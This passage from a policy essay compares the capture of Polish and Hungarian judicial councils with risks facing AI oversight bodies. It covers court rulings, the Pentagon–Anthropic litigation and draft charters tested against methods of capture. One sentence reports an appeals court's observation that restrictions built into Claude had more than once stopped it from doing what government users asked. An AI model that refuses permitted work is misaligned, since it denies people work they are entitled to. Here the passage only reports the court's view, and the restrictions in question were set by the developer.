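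*Wałęsa* (November 2023) concerned a defamation case that Lech Wałęsa, the former president, won in 2011 against a man who had accused him of informing for the communist secret police. Years later the justice minister, who was also chief prosecutor, used a new kind of appeal to reopen the case, and a Supreme Court chamber filled through the captured council reversed the result. The Strasbourg court found that the minister had abused the procedure and that the faults in Polish appointments were systemic. It paused several hundred similar complaints and gave Poland a year to correct the faults, then extended the deadline. Three years after the judgment, Poland still has no law correcting them.

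These judgments compensated individual applicants and gave other courts a shared definition of the problem. Neither court could dismiss a council member or annul the 2017 law. The government ignored the rulings that would have ended its control of appointments, and a friendly Constitutional Tribunal supplied legal grounds for doing so. In October 2021 the Tribunal held that parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, conflicted with Poland's constitution.

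### Money and membership

The EU could withhold much more money from Hungary than it could collect in fines. In December 2022 member states froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds under a regulation that protects the EU budget from breaches of the rule of law. The Commission withheld most of the rest of Hungary's €22 billion in regional funding under separate conditions, some of which concerned the courts. Hungary responded by reforming its judicial council in 2023.

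The Commission then made €10.2 billion available in December 2023, the day before a summit at which Viktor Orbán had threatened to block membership talks with Ukraine. It denied any connection, but the European Parliament sued it over the decision. The money secured the changes on the Commission's list but little else, since the heads of the Kúria and the judicial office kept their posts.

In June 2022 the European Commission approved Poland's plan for €35.4 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, with payment subject to conditions that included abolishing the Disciplinary Chamber. Poland replaced the chamber the following month, but the Commission was not satisfied with the new disciplinary rules and paid no regular instalments while PiS governed. In February 2024, two months after Donald Tusk took office, the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion in recovery and regional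 funds. The new justice minister had given it an action plan, but parliament had not yet changed the law on the council. Withholding the money longer would have punished a government that wanted the reform, but releasing it gave up the EU's strongest means of pressure before the reform had passed.

The European Network of Councils for the Judiciary suspended Poland's council in September 2018 and expelled it in October 2021, the first time the network had expelled a member. The Polish government lost no money or power, but the expulsion recorded the judgment of foreign judges, most of whom had no stake in Polish politics, that Poland's council was no longer independent.

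The new council now wants that judgment reversed. Its chair, Dariusz Zawistowski, said in Rzeczpospolita's *Nowy szef KRS* (2026) that membership proves a council meets the standard of independence. He met the network's board in July and secured invitations to its working groups, but its general assembly will not meet until June 2027. Zawistowski admits that outsiders may find the case difficult, because parliament elected his council under formally the same rules as before.

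### Judges who refused

Most Polish judges could not stop the 2017 law, but they could decline to cooperate with it. Hardly any stood for the council in 2018, and many refused to seek promotion through it. The judges' associations Iustitia and Themis kept records of disciplinary cases, briefed foreign institutions and organised protests. In January 2020 judges from across Europe marched through Warsaw in their robes with their Polish colleagues. Judges also raised the question that led to *A.K.*, so their resistance and the European rulings depended on each other.

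Individual judges were punished for resisting. Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge, had let journalists hear him criticise prosecutors for dropping an inquiry into a disputed vote in parliament. In November 2020 the Disciplinary Chamber lifted his immunity, suspended him and cut his pay by a quarter. He returned to work two years later, after the chamber had closed.

Šipulová (2025), in *Judges as Actors of Democratic Resilience*, argues that judges can resist in many ways, but that weak legal safeguards expose them to reprisals, the public may not accept them as political actors, and their professional culture may teach them to stay silent. She also notes that researchers have hardly studied whether resistance works. Poland's experience suggests that refusing to apply for posts denies a captured council good candidates, but also leaves the posts to people with fewer scruples, or to young lawyers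 who have no other way into the profession.

### Three thousand judges

The captured council sat from March 2018 to May 2026, and about 3,000 judges owe a first appointment or a promotion to it. All of them have decided cases, and people have divorced, inherited and gone to prison as a result. Dismissing all of these judges would repeat the method of the 2017 reform, but keeping them all would reward that reform.

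The justice ministry's plan, as first presented in 2025, divided the judges into three groups. Young judges appointed straight from judicial training would stay, because they had had no other route. Judges whom the council had promoted would return to their previous courts and could compete again. Lawyers and prosecutors who had joined from outside would lose their judgeships. Most past rulings would stand. In 2024, the Venice Commission had advised against cancelling every appointment by statute and wanted some individual assessment with a right to appeal.

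The Sejm passed the bill on 22 October by 231 votes to 200, with six abstentions (Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm za ustawą praworządnościową. Reforma Żurka skazana na weto Karola Nawrockiego* (2026)). President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it on 30 November, nine months after vetoing the bill to let judges elect the council again. He argued that it would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine the president's constitutional power to appoint them. The coalition cannot override him because it lacks the required three fifths of the votes, which would have been 263 on the October turnout.

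Zbigniew Kapiński, the president of the Supreme Court, prefers a one-sentence law confirming every appointment, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Krajowa Rada Sądownictwa o nowych sędziach TK. Trybunał* (2026). This would end the uncertainty at once, but it would not satisfy the European Court of Human Rights. It would also confirm his own appointment, which was made through the contested council.

The new council is considering another route, a complaint to the Constitutional Tribunal in the new year. Experts quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Nie tylko marszałek Czarzasty. KRS szykuje swoje skargi do TK* (2026) doubt this can work unless the president signs a law. The two bodies have also denied each other's authority. In June the council said that the Tribunal's panels were improper because some elected judges could not take their seats, and the Tribunal told the council to stop using its powers.

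The coalition has weakened its own case for repairing the courts. In September it elected Maciej Berek, a minister until the month before, to the Tribunal, although in 2024 it had passed a bill to bar recent politicians from that court. Notes from Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026) reports that Berek's supporters call him a technocrat. Even so, his election makes it easier for the president to present the dispute as one between rival parties' judges. Any litigant can still challenge a judge's status, and some judges expect Poland to face penalties of many millions.

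### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Outside checks faced a test in the United States in 2026, when the government used sweeping powers against an AI developer without published standards for their use. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for every lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

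The government argued that a private company should not hold a veto over military operations, and that other suppliers had not asked for one. In a four-page memorandum, it added that AI models are easy to manipulate, that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. It also complained that the company had been hostile in the press.

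Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The courts came to opposite conclusions:

| | Federal court in northern California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement power | A 2018 supply-chain security act |
| Meaning of the risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | A supplier's conduct can be enough, whatever its motive |
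| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | To obtain a contract term it considered essential |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

The first court had provisionally blocked the measures by late March, within a month. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains why the court later made the block permanent. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it cannot alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The law required the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures, but the record mentioned none. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to the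 company about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Judge Rita Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon more deference. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and held that the president and the secretary must balance such risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling lets the government treat an open contractual limit like covert sabotage. CCIA backed Anthropic in court, but the dissenting judge made much the same point. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse,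 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

The difference between the laws mattered a great deal. The 2010 power has a narrow definition and a list of steps, so the judge could compare what the Pentagon did with what Congress required. The looser wording of the 2018 act left more room for deference. As in Poland, professionals also showed solidarity. Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main rivals, acted in a personal capacity to file a brief supporting Anthropic, and retired military officers and 149 former judges also filed in its support. The briefs made it harder to dismiss the dispute as one company's grievance, though they could not decide the case.

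### The June export directive

In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently without giving detailed reasons, which left a court less to examine. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government had good reason to worry about tools that make cyberattacks easier. But the order came after Anthropic had briefed officials for two months, it rested on no published standard, and it applied to one company when its competitors may have had similar models. A large group of security experts criticised it within days.

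The department later withdrew the order. It is hard to tell how much the criticism contributed, because Anthropic's customers, including those in government, also had reason to complain. The withdrawal restored access, but unlike a judgment it set no precedent, so a future secretary could issue the same order. Only the other episode had a written record, and it produced a ruling that other companies can use.

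### Outside defences for an AI body

Courts can protect an AI company from a captured regulator much more easily than they can protect the public from one. Anthropic had lawyers, a measurable loss and a right to sue. If a testing institute became too lenient, the developer would have no reason to sue, and in the United States other people would usually have to show a concrete injury before a federal court would hear them. Polish litigants were better placed, because anyone who appeared before a judge whose status was in doubt could object.

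The law that creates an AI oversight body could narrow this gap by letting the body sue when a minister withholds its powers or suppresses a finding, as Hungary's council has been able to do since 2023. The law could also give this right to a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman. Ministers should also have to give written reasons before they overrule the body, since the Pentagon's thin memorandum allowed a judge to test its claims. Secret evidence could go to a judge with the necessary clearance.

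American states provide a backup to federal oversight because a president cannot dismiss their officials. If CAISI stopped testing, Illinois would still require audits from 2028. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But Congress can override state laws, and the White House has pressed it to do so. States also lack access to classified evidence.

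Foreign institutions have the most influence where they control something the government or its companies want. The EU could withhold money from Poland. It can't do that to the United States, but it controls access to its own market, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, including American ones. The AI Office could therefore demand documents about a model that a captured American institute had passed. The Office would be a weaker check on a European government, and it would not be a check on the Commission itself.

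The network of AI institutes could copy the judicial councils' network more directly by publishing conditions for membership, such as the right to release results without a minister's approval, and suspending institutes that no longer meet them. Suspension would need practical consequences, such as exclusion from joint tests, because Poland's government easily tolerated its judicial council's expulsion from the councils' network. Suspending the American institute would deprive the network of its most important partner, so the threat would be more credible against smaller members.

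Publication rights cost less and work faster than any of these. An institute could be required to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date unless a named official ordered a delay in writing. Any delay could also be made public, so that a minister could still suppress a dangerous detail, but not secretly.

Whistleblowers are the last resort when publication fails. California protects employees of large developers who assess catastrophic risks and report a serious danger, and since August 2026 the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Both protections are mainly useful against companies. Staff at CAISI have federal whistleblower protection, but it depends partly on the Office of Special Counsel, whose head President Trump dismissed in February 2025. An AI law should let institute staff report directly to a legislative committee, including its opposition members,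 and let courts reinstate them if they lose their jobs for it.

Undoing the damage from capture should be easier for an AI oversight body than for Poland's courts, if the body keeps its evidence. Nobody can easily rerun eight years of trials, but a new team can repeat an evaluation if the body has stored the test questions, the model's answers and a record of which version it tested, and if the developer still has that version. The body should keep copies with an organisation outside the government's control, such as a national archive or a partner institute abroad, because captured leaders would have a reason to delete the originals.

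## A draft charter tested against known methods of capture

Courts and foreign partners usually step in after an oversight body has been captured, so its founding law has to protect it until then. How well each safeguard in that law works also depends on the others. For example, a government that ends every member's term early gains little unless it can also choose the successors, in which case it controls the whole body.

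The two draft charters below, one for a parliamentary state and one for the United States, have ten clauses each. "Evidence" marks a rule for which a documented case or study suggests that the rule, or its absence, affected the result. "Judgment" marks a rule based on reasoning alone.

### A parliamentary version

1. Appointing bodies: the government, the national academies, a group of consumer, labour and civil rights organisations, and the AI developers each fill their own seats. A panel of three foreign experts and three retired judges screens every candidate for financial interests. (Evidence for foreign screening, judgment on the rest.)
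2. Seats: government four, scientists four, the public four, developers three. General standards need eight of the 15 votes. Decisions on a particular model need seven of the 12 votes that developers do not hold. (Judgment.)
3. Terms: members serve six years, once. Five seats fall vacant every two years, and the founding members draw lots for terms of two, four or six years. Later changes to terms apply only to new members. (Evidence for staggering, judgment on the length.)
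4. Removal: only a court may remove a member, for serious misconduct, incapacity or a concealed interest. The government publishes the reasons for any early departure. (Evidence for the court, judgment on the rest.)
5. Powers: the body may hold back a model for 90 days if it finds a danger on a list that parliament has approved. A minister may end or extend the hold by giving parliament written reasons. If testing overruns its deadline, the deadline moves once, by 30 days, and the director then decides on the results so far. No other agency may replace the body in any task without parliament's consent. (Evidence that weak powers fail, judgment on the limits.)
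6. Budget: parliament fixes it for five years. Developers pay a levy into a common pool. (Judgment.)
7. Access: developers of the most capable models must open them to the body, including models they use only internally. A public draw assigns each developer an auditor, whom the pool pays, and the body repeats a fifth of every auditor's tests. (Evidence for the auditing rules, judgment on access.)
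8. Publication: the body publishes a summary of each evaluation within 60 days, along with the number of models it received and the access it had. A named official may delay a summary, but only in writing and in public. (Judgment.)
9. Vacancies: the screening panel keeps three reserves for each group of seats. A draw puts one of them in an empty seat the same day, and the appointing body has 60 days to choose someone else. (Evidence that deadlock happens, judgment on the remedy.)
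10. Review: the body revises its tests every year after public consultation, or faster in an emergency. Foreign institutes review the body every four years. The charter has no expiry date. (Judgment.)

Only the auditing rules are based on a randomised trial, the one in Gujarat. The clause on powers draws on Vallbé's finding that councils were associated with better compliance only where they had real powers, among other conditions. Evidence from Ukraine's new courts supports foreign screening, and Bulgaria's council, whose term expired, shows why vacancies need a default rule.

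The yearly revision follows *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which borrows from international banking rules and warns that a fixed reporting format would "calcify". Public consultation on the revisions matters as much as their speed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that a body that keeps updating its own standards stays open to influence from the most technically capable party involved.

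### An American version

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss the members of such a board at will if the board exercises executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Supreme Court counts an agency as exercising that power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. But the Court also accepted that some offices Congress creates may have no executive power.

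Before the ruling, Campbell (2026) proposed placing an agency's executive functions under the president and insulating its legislative and adjudicative functions from presidential control. The Court has since treated the Federal Trade Commission's rulemaking and in-house adjudication as executive, which rules out most of the insulation Campbell proposed. A centre that only tests and publishes may still qualify for protection, so the American charter separates it from a commission with binding powers.

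Asking the Senate to confirm the centre's director would add scrutiny but might weaken the argument that the director is an inferior officer, whom Congress may still be able to protect from dismissal. The Commerce Secretary therefore appoints the director.

1. Appointing bodies: the Commerce Secretary appoints the centre's director, and publishes reasons if the choice is not on the screening panel's public shortlist. The president appoints a five-member commission with the Senate's consent. (Judgment.)
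2. Seats: no more than three commissioners may belong to one party, and the commission needs four votes to act. A 15-member board, divided as in the parliamentary version, advises the centre. (Judgment.)
3. Terms: five years for the director and the commissioners, with one commissioner's term ending each year. (Judgment.)
4. Removal: the Secretary may dismiss the director only for cause and after a hearing. The president may dismiss commissioners at will. (Judgment.)
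5. Powers: the statute itself bars the release of a covered model until 90 days after its developer files it with the centre. The commission may shorten or extend the wait. The Justice Department and state attorneys general may both sue to enforce it, and state AI laws stay in force. (Judgment.)
6. Budget: developers' fees go straight to the centre, without a yearly vote or a request from its director. (Judgment.)
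7. Access: each filing includes the model and its test records. The auditing rules match the parliamentary version, and the commission approves the list of auditors. (Evidence for the auditing rules.)
8. Publication: the centre publishes a summary before the 90 days end. Anyone may sue for one that is overdue. (Judgment.)
9. Vacancies: a career deputy with the director's qualifications takes over the same day. The 90-day wait continues even if the commission is empty. (Judgment.)
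10. Review: Congress's own auditors examine the centre every two years. The advisory board may, by two thirds, send Congress a bill updating the definitions, and both chambers must vote on it. (Judgment.)

The enforcement rule has precedents. Congress already lets state attorneys general enforce the federal law on children's online privacy, and the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone who is denied government records sue for them without showing any other harm.

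The rule on bills adapts a proposal in the Daily Journal's *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*. Under that proposal, agencies would draft legislation by bipartisan supermajority, and their bills would be guaranteed a vote without a Senate filibuster. Either chamber could abandon such a rule at any time.

The fixed wait has a drawback. OpenAI's proposal would make federal testing compulsory but let developers release a model if the testers missed their deadline. Khan objects that this rule would constrain developers least when the testers were most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension. The parliamentary version includes one. In the American version, only the commission can extend the wait, because a centre that could do so would look much more like a regulator with executive power.

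### Five attacks

The table names the clause in each charter that does most to slow an attack and the one that gives way.

| Attack | Parliamentary version | American version | First to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the electors | Terms delay it, appointing bodies fail | Senate consent delays it, the shortlist fails | Academies and consumer groups, or the Senate |
| End all terms early | Vacancies delay it, removal fails | The fixed wait limits the damage, terms fail | The dismissed members |
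| Move powers to a new office | Parliament's consent delays it, access may fail | Filing with the centre delays it, the commission fails | Developers |
| Take over from within | Repeated tests delay it, yearly revision fails | Repeated tests delay it, the advisory board fails | Foreign institutes, if anyone |
| Cut off money or access | The five-year budget delays it, access fails | Automatic fees delay it, publication fails unless someone sues | Staff, then readers of the published figures |

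Suppose a parliamentary majority lets ministers choose every future member. Sitting members keep their seats, so the government gains control only as terms end. If each departing group of five includes one developer, replacing the group gives the government four votes on particular models. A new government would need two rounds, or two to four years, to reach seven votes. A government that already held its own four seats might need only one round, if three of the departing members were scientists or public members. Raising the threshold to eight would prevent this, but any five members could then block a decision. The screening panel checks for financial interests, not loyalty to a minister, so it would not help much.

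An American president does not need to replace the electors, because the administration already appoints the commissioners and the director. The Senate can reject a commissioner, but no one can reject a director. The published shortlist would at least show when the Secretary had ignored it.

A parliamentary government would gain very little by ending all terms early if it did not also change who elects the members. Reserve members would take the seats that day, and each group would then choose its own successors, so the government would end up with the four seats it was already due. Poland's 2017 law changed the electors and ended the terms together. The charter would not delay a government that did the same, because the same act could repeal every protection. Putting the clauses in the constitution would help where a government lacks the votes to amend it.

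The US president can dismiss all five commissioners in a day. Nobody could then extend the 90-day wait for a dangerous model or a disfavoured company, but the wait would still apply, and the states could enforce it. The director's protection is less certain. On Bomboy's reading, the lack of a hearing decided Lisa Cook's case, so the charter requires a hearing, but the courts could still strike down the whole clause protecting the director.

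Moving the body's powers to another agency is easier to disguise. The parliamentary charter requires parliament's consent only to replace the body, so a security agency could test models alongside it without that consent. If developers began to favour the agency, the published count of models the body received would show it within a year or so.

The US president can also shift control over agencies without transferring any office. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Order to Curb Independent Agencies Has an Open Legal Path* describes an order that bars independent agencies from publishing significant regulatory actions until a White House office has seen them. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks. The same requirement would apply to a commission on AI.

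An existing agency can also weaken the states. Days after *Slaughter*, the Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement asserting that its founding act could override certain state AI laws, although the act has no clause saying so. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, notes that the statement closely follows the administration's AI agenda. The American charter must therefore expressly preserve state laws, since state attorneys general are its main defence once the commission is gone.

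Capture from within is the hardest kind to detect. Neither board appoints its own electors, so neither could copy Georgia's circular elections. The division of seats also keeps developers from winning a vote with the support of only one other group, but votes matter less if developers write the tests. Khan warns that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime". Developers could gain this control openly through the yearly revision, with each change looking like a technical improvement.

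Mehta would let laboratory staff join the groups that respond to reported dangers only in rotation and under recusal rules. The group on loss of control would also have to be independent of the company whose report it is handling. Both rules belong in the body's procedures. Foreign institutes that repeat tests would catch a softened result, but they would not catch a test that was too easy unless they had written tests of their own.

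A government can cut off an oversight body's money in several ways. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American testing centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to Khan, a draft House bill implied about $100 million. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, reports that the Trump administration cut off funds to the council that supports federal inspectors general, closing reporting portals for whistleblowers. Guaranteed funds can also fail if someone has to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve on request, and in February 2025 its acting head requested none. Automatic fees avoid that problem, but a president could still freeze hiring and leave the money unspent.

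Developers can restrict access while the number of tests stays the same. Mehta's proposal offers a way to measure this. It multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access:

| Access | Weight |
|---|---|
| The model's full internals | 1.0 |
| Permission to retrain the model | 0.7 |
| A programming interface with raised usage limits | 0.4 |
| The ordinary programming interface | 0.2 |

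If a developer moved a fully independent tester from retraining access to the ordinary interface, 1,000 hours of testing would count as 200 instead of 700. Mehta calls the weights illustrative, but even rough weights would make an unannounced cut in access visible in published figures.

### Safeguards that harm one another

Long terms protect whoever gets the seats first. In Hungary, nine-year appointments kept two court leaders in office after the government that chose them had lost power. Suppose a founding government fills the whole board with allies, and its successor then appoints independent people to every vacancy. The staggered terms that slow a hostile government's takeover would also slow the replacement of those allies. If the allies still fill half of the vacancies, independent members never gain a majority. Without the draw for the founding members' terms, all of them would leave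 at once after six years.

When appointments need a high vote threshold and there is no default if the vote fails, a minority can choose between keeping the old members and leaving seats empty, as Spain's parties found. The four-vote threshold in the American charter is safe only because the 90-day wait does not depend on a vote, so vacant seats cannot block a model or release one early.

Strong powers are dangerous when one group dominates the body. Slovakia's council had broad powers over judges' careers, which made it worth capturing. The safest order for an AI body is to fill its seats, have it publish several evaluations, and only then give it the power to hold back a model. Khan raises a related problem with OpenAI's plan, which would override state safety laws and set up a federal regime. Overriding the state laws takes one sentence in a statute, but developing the testing methods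 could take years. If Congress overrode the state laws first, neither the state nor the federal rules would work until those methods were ready.

### The case against insulation

The most principled objection is that nobody elected the body. In *Slaughter*, the Court quoted the warning in the Federalist Papers, the 1780s essays defending the Constitution, that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". It also doubted that insulating agencies makes them neutral, reasoning that officials who escape the president's control often become more subservient to Congress.

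Freedman, in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, offers much of the best reply. Measuring what a model can do is a technical task, and deciding what to do about it is a political one, so only the measuring needs to be insulated from politics. Under the parliamentary charter, a minister can override the body but has to explain why, so voters can see whom to blame more clearly than if the minister had pressured the body in a private phone call. Choosing what to measure is also partly a political decision, so parliament, not the body, approves the list of dangers.

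Another objection is that a central regulator could be turned against firms or critics. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, worries less about capture by AI companies than by the professions AI threatens, including teachers, doctors and lawyers. Each could press a central regulator to slow the technology down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check an AI system's work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly. The charter is vulnerable here because it gives labour organisations a share of four seats. Restricting the mandate to a short list of catastrophic dangers limits the risk, since a mandate to test whether AI systems help with biological weapons gives nobody grounds to demand that lawyers review contracts.

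The opposite danger is favouritism. Wilf-Townsend cites the economist Luigi Zingales on a "Medici vicious circle", in which companies use market power to gain political power, and political power to gain more market power. With only a handful of developers, a government could reward one as easily as punish another. But the lack of an AI regulator did not protect Anthropic in 2026, when the administration used procurement and export powers against it. If an oversight body had published standards, courts and rival experts could have compared those decisions with them.

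Ball's alternative is private governance. The government would authorise competing private bodies to certify developers that chose to join, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that a government monopoly would be slow to adopt new technology and short of money, citing the Commerce Department bureau that enforces chip export controls with outdated computer systems. The American centre's budget suggests that Ball is right about money.

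Developers would have a conflict of interest because they would choose their own certifiers, as they choose auditors in Illinois, although Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Khan adds that private assessors make sense when there are more assessments than officials can handle, but there are only about five leading American developers. Government testers would avoid the conflict of interest and might be quicker to set up.

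Private status does not guarantee protection in the United States either. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, has argued in court that FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator and a popular model for AI oversight, violates the Constitution's rules on appointing officers. In 2025 President Trump removed most of the board of the US Institute of Peace, which Congress had founded as a nonprofit. According to the court opinion on FindLaw, the institute said it was not part of the federal government, while the administration said the institute exercised executive power. A district judge sided with the institute, but an appeals court suspended the ruling within weeks.

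Freedman goes further and says the independence of American agencies was "partly an illusion" even before *Slaughter*, because commissioners who defied a president always faced consequences and those who complied could expect rewards. Hayo and Voigt found a weak link between independence in law and in practice, which gives this some support. Freedman would rely instead on accredited private testers whose reputations protect them. But an official has to grant the accreditation, and a president can dismiss that official. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes such testers, and Ball was a fellow there.

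Legal rules are still useful if they make interference slower and easier to see. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, officials told the American testing centre in June 2026 to pause its public reports on models. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and in early November the centre had still not resumed publishing its research. No law set a date for the reports, whereas under the American charter any citizen could have gone to court the day after the first one was due.
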